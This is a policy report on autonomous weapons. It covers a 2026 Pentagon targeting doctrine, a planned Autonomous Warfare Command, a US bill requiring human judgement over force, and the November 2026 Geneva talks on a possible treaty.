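According to NDTV, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes a future in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the same document, it warns against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

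In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. By early December an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Some members of Congress want to write a requirement for human judgement into law, so that a president could not change it by memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The bill repeats the directive's vague phrase, so it would protect the principle but not define how much judgement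 is enough.

### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By then, a group of government experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument" as a possible basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations.

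About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). At the conference, which ended on 21 November, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports, but did not commit to making it binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

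The failed proposal addressed machines that kill without human control or accountability, an issue close to Sparrow's 2007 objection. The International Committee of the Red Cross raised a different concern, that these weapons are unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. A treaty requiring predictable weapons would allow some rule-bound robots but would probably exclude those with full discretion, however good their judgement.

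The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. Some observers and former military officials therefore think states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Activists say armed forces in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet on a large scale.
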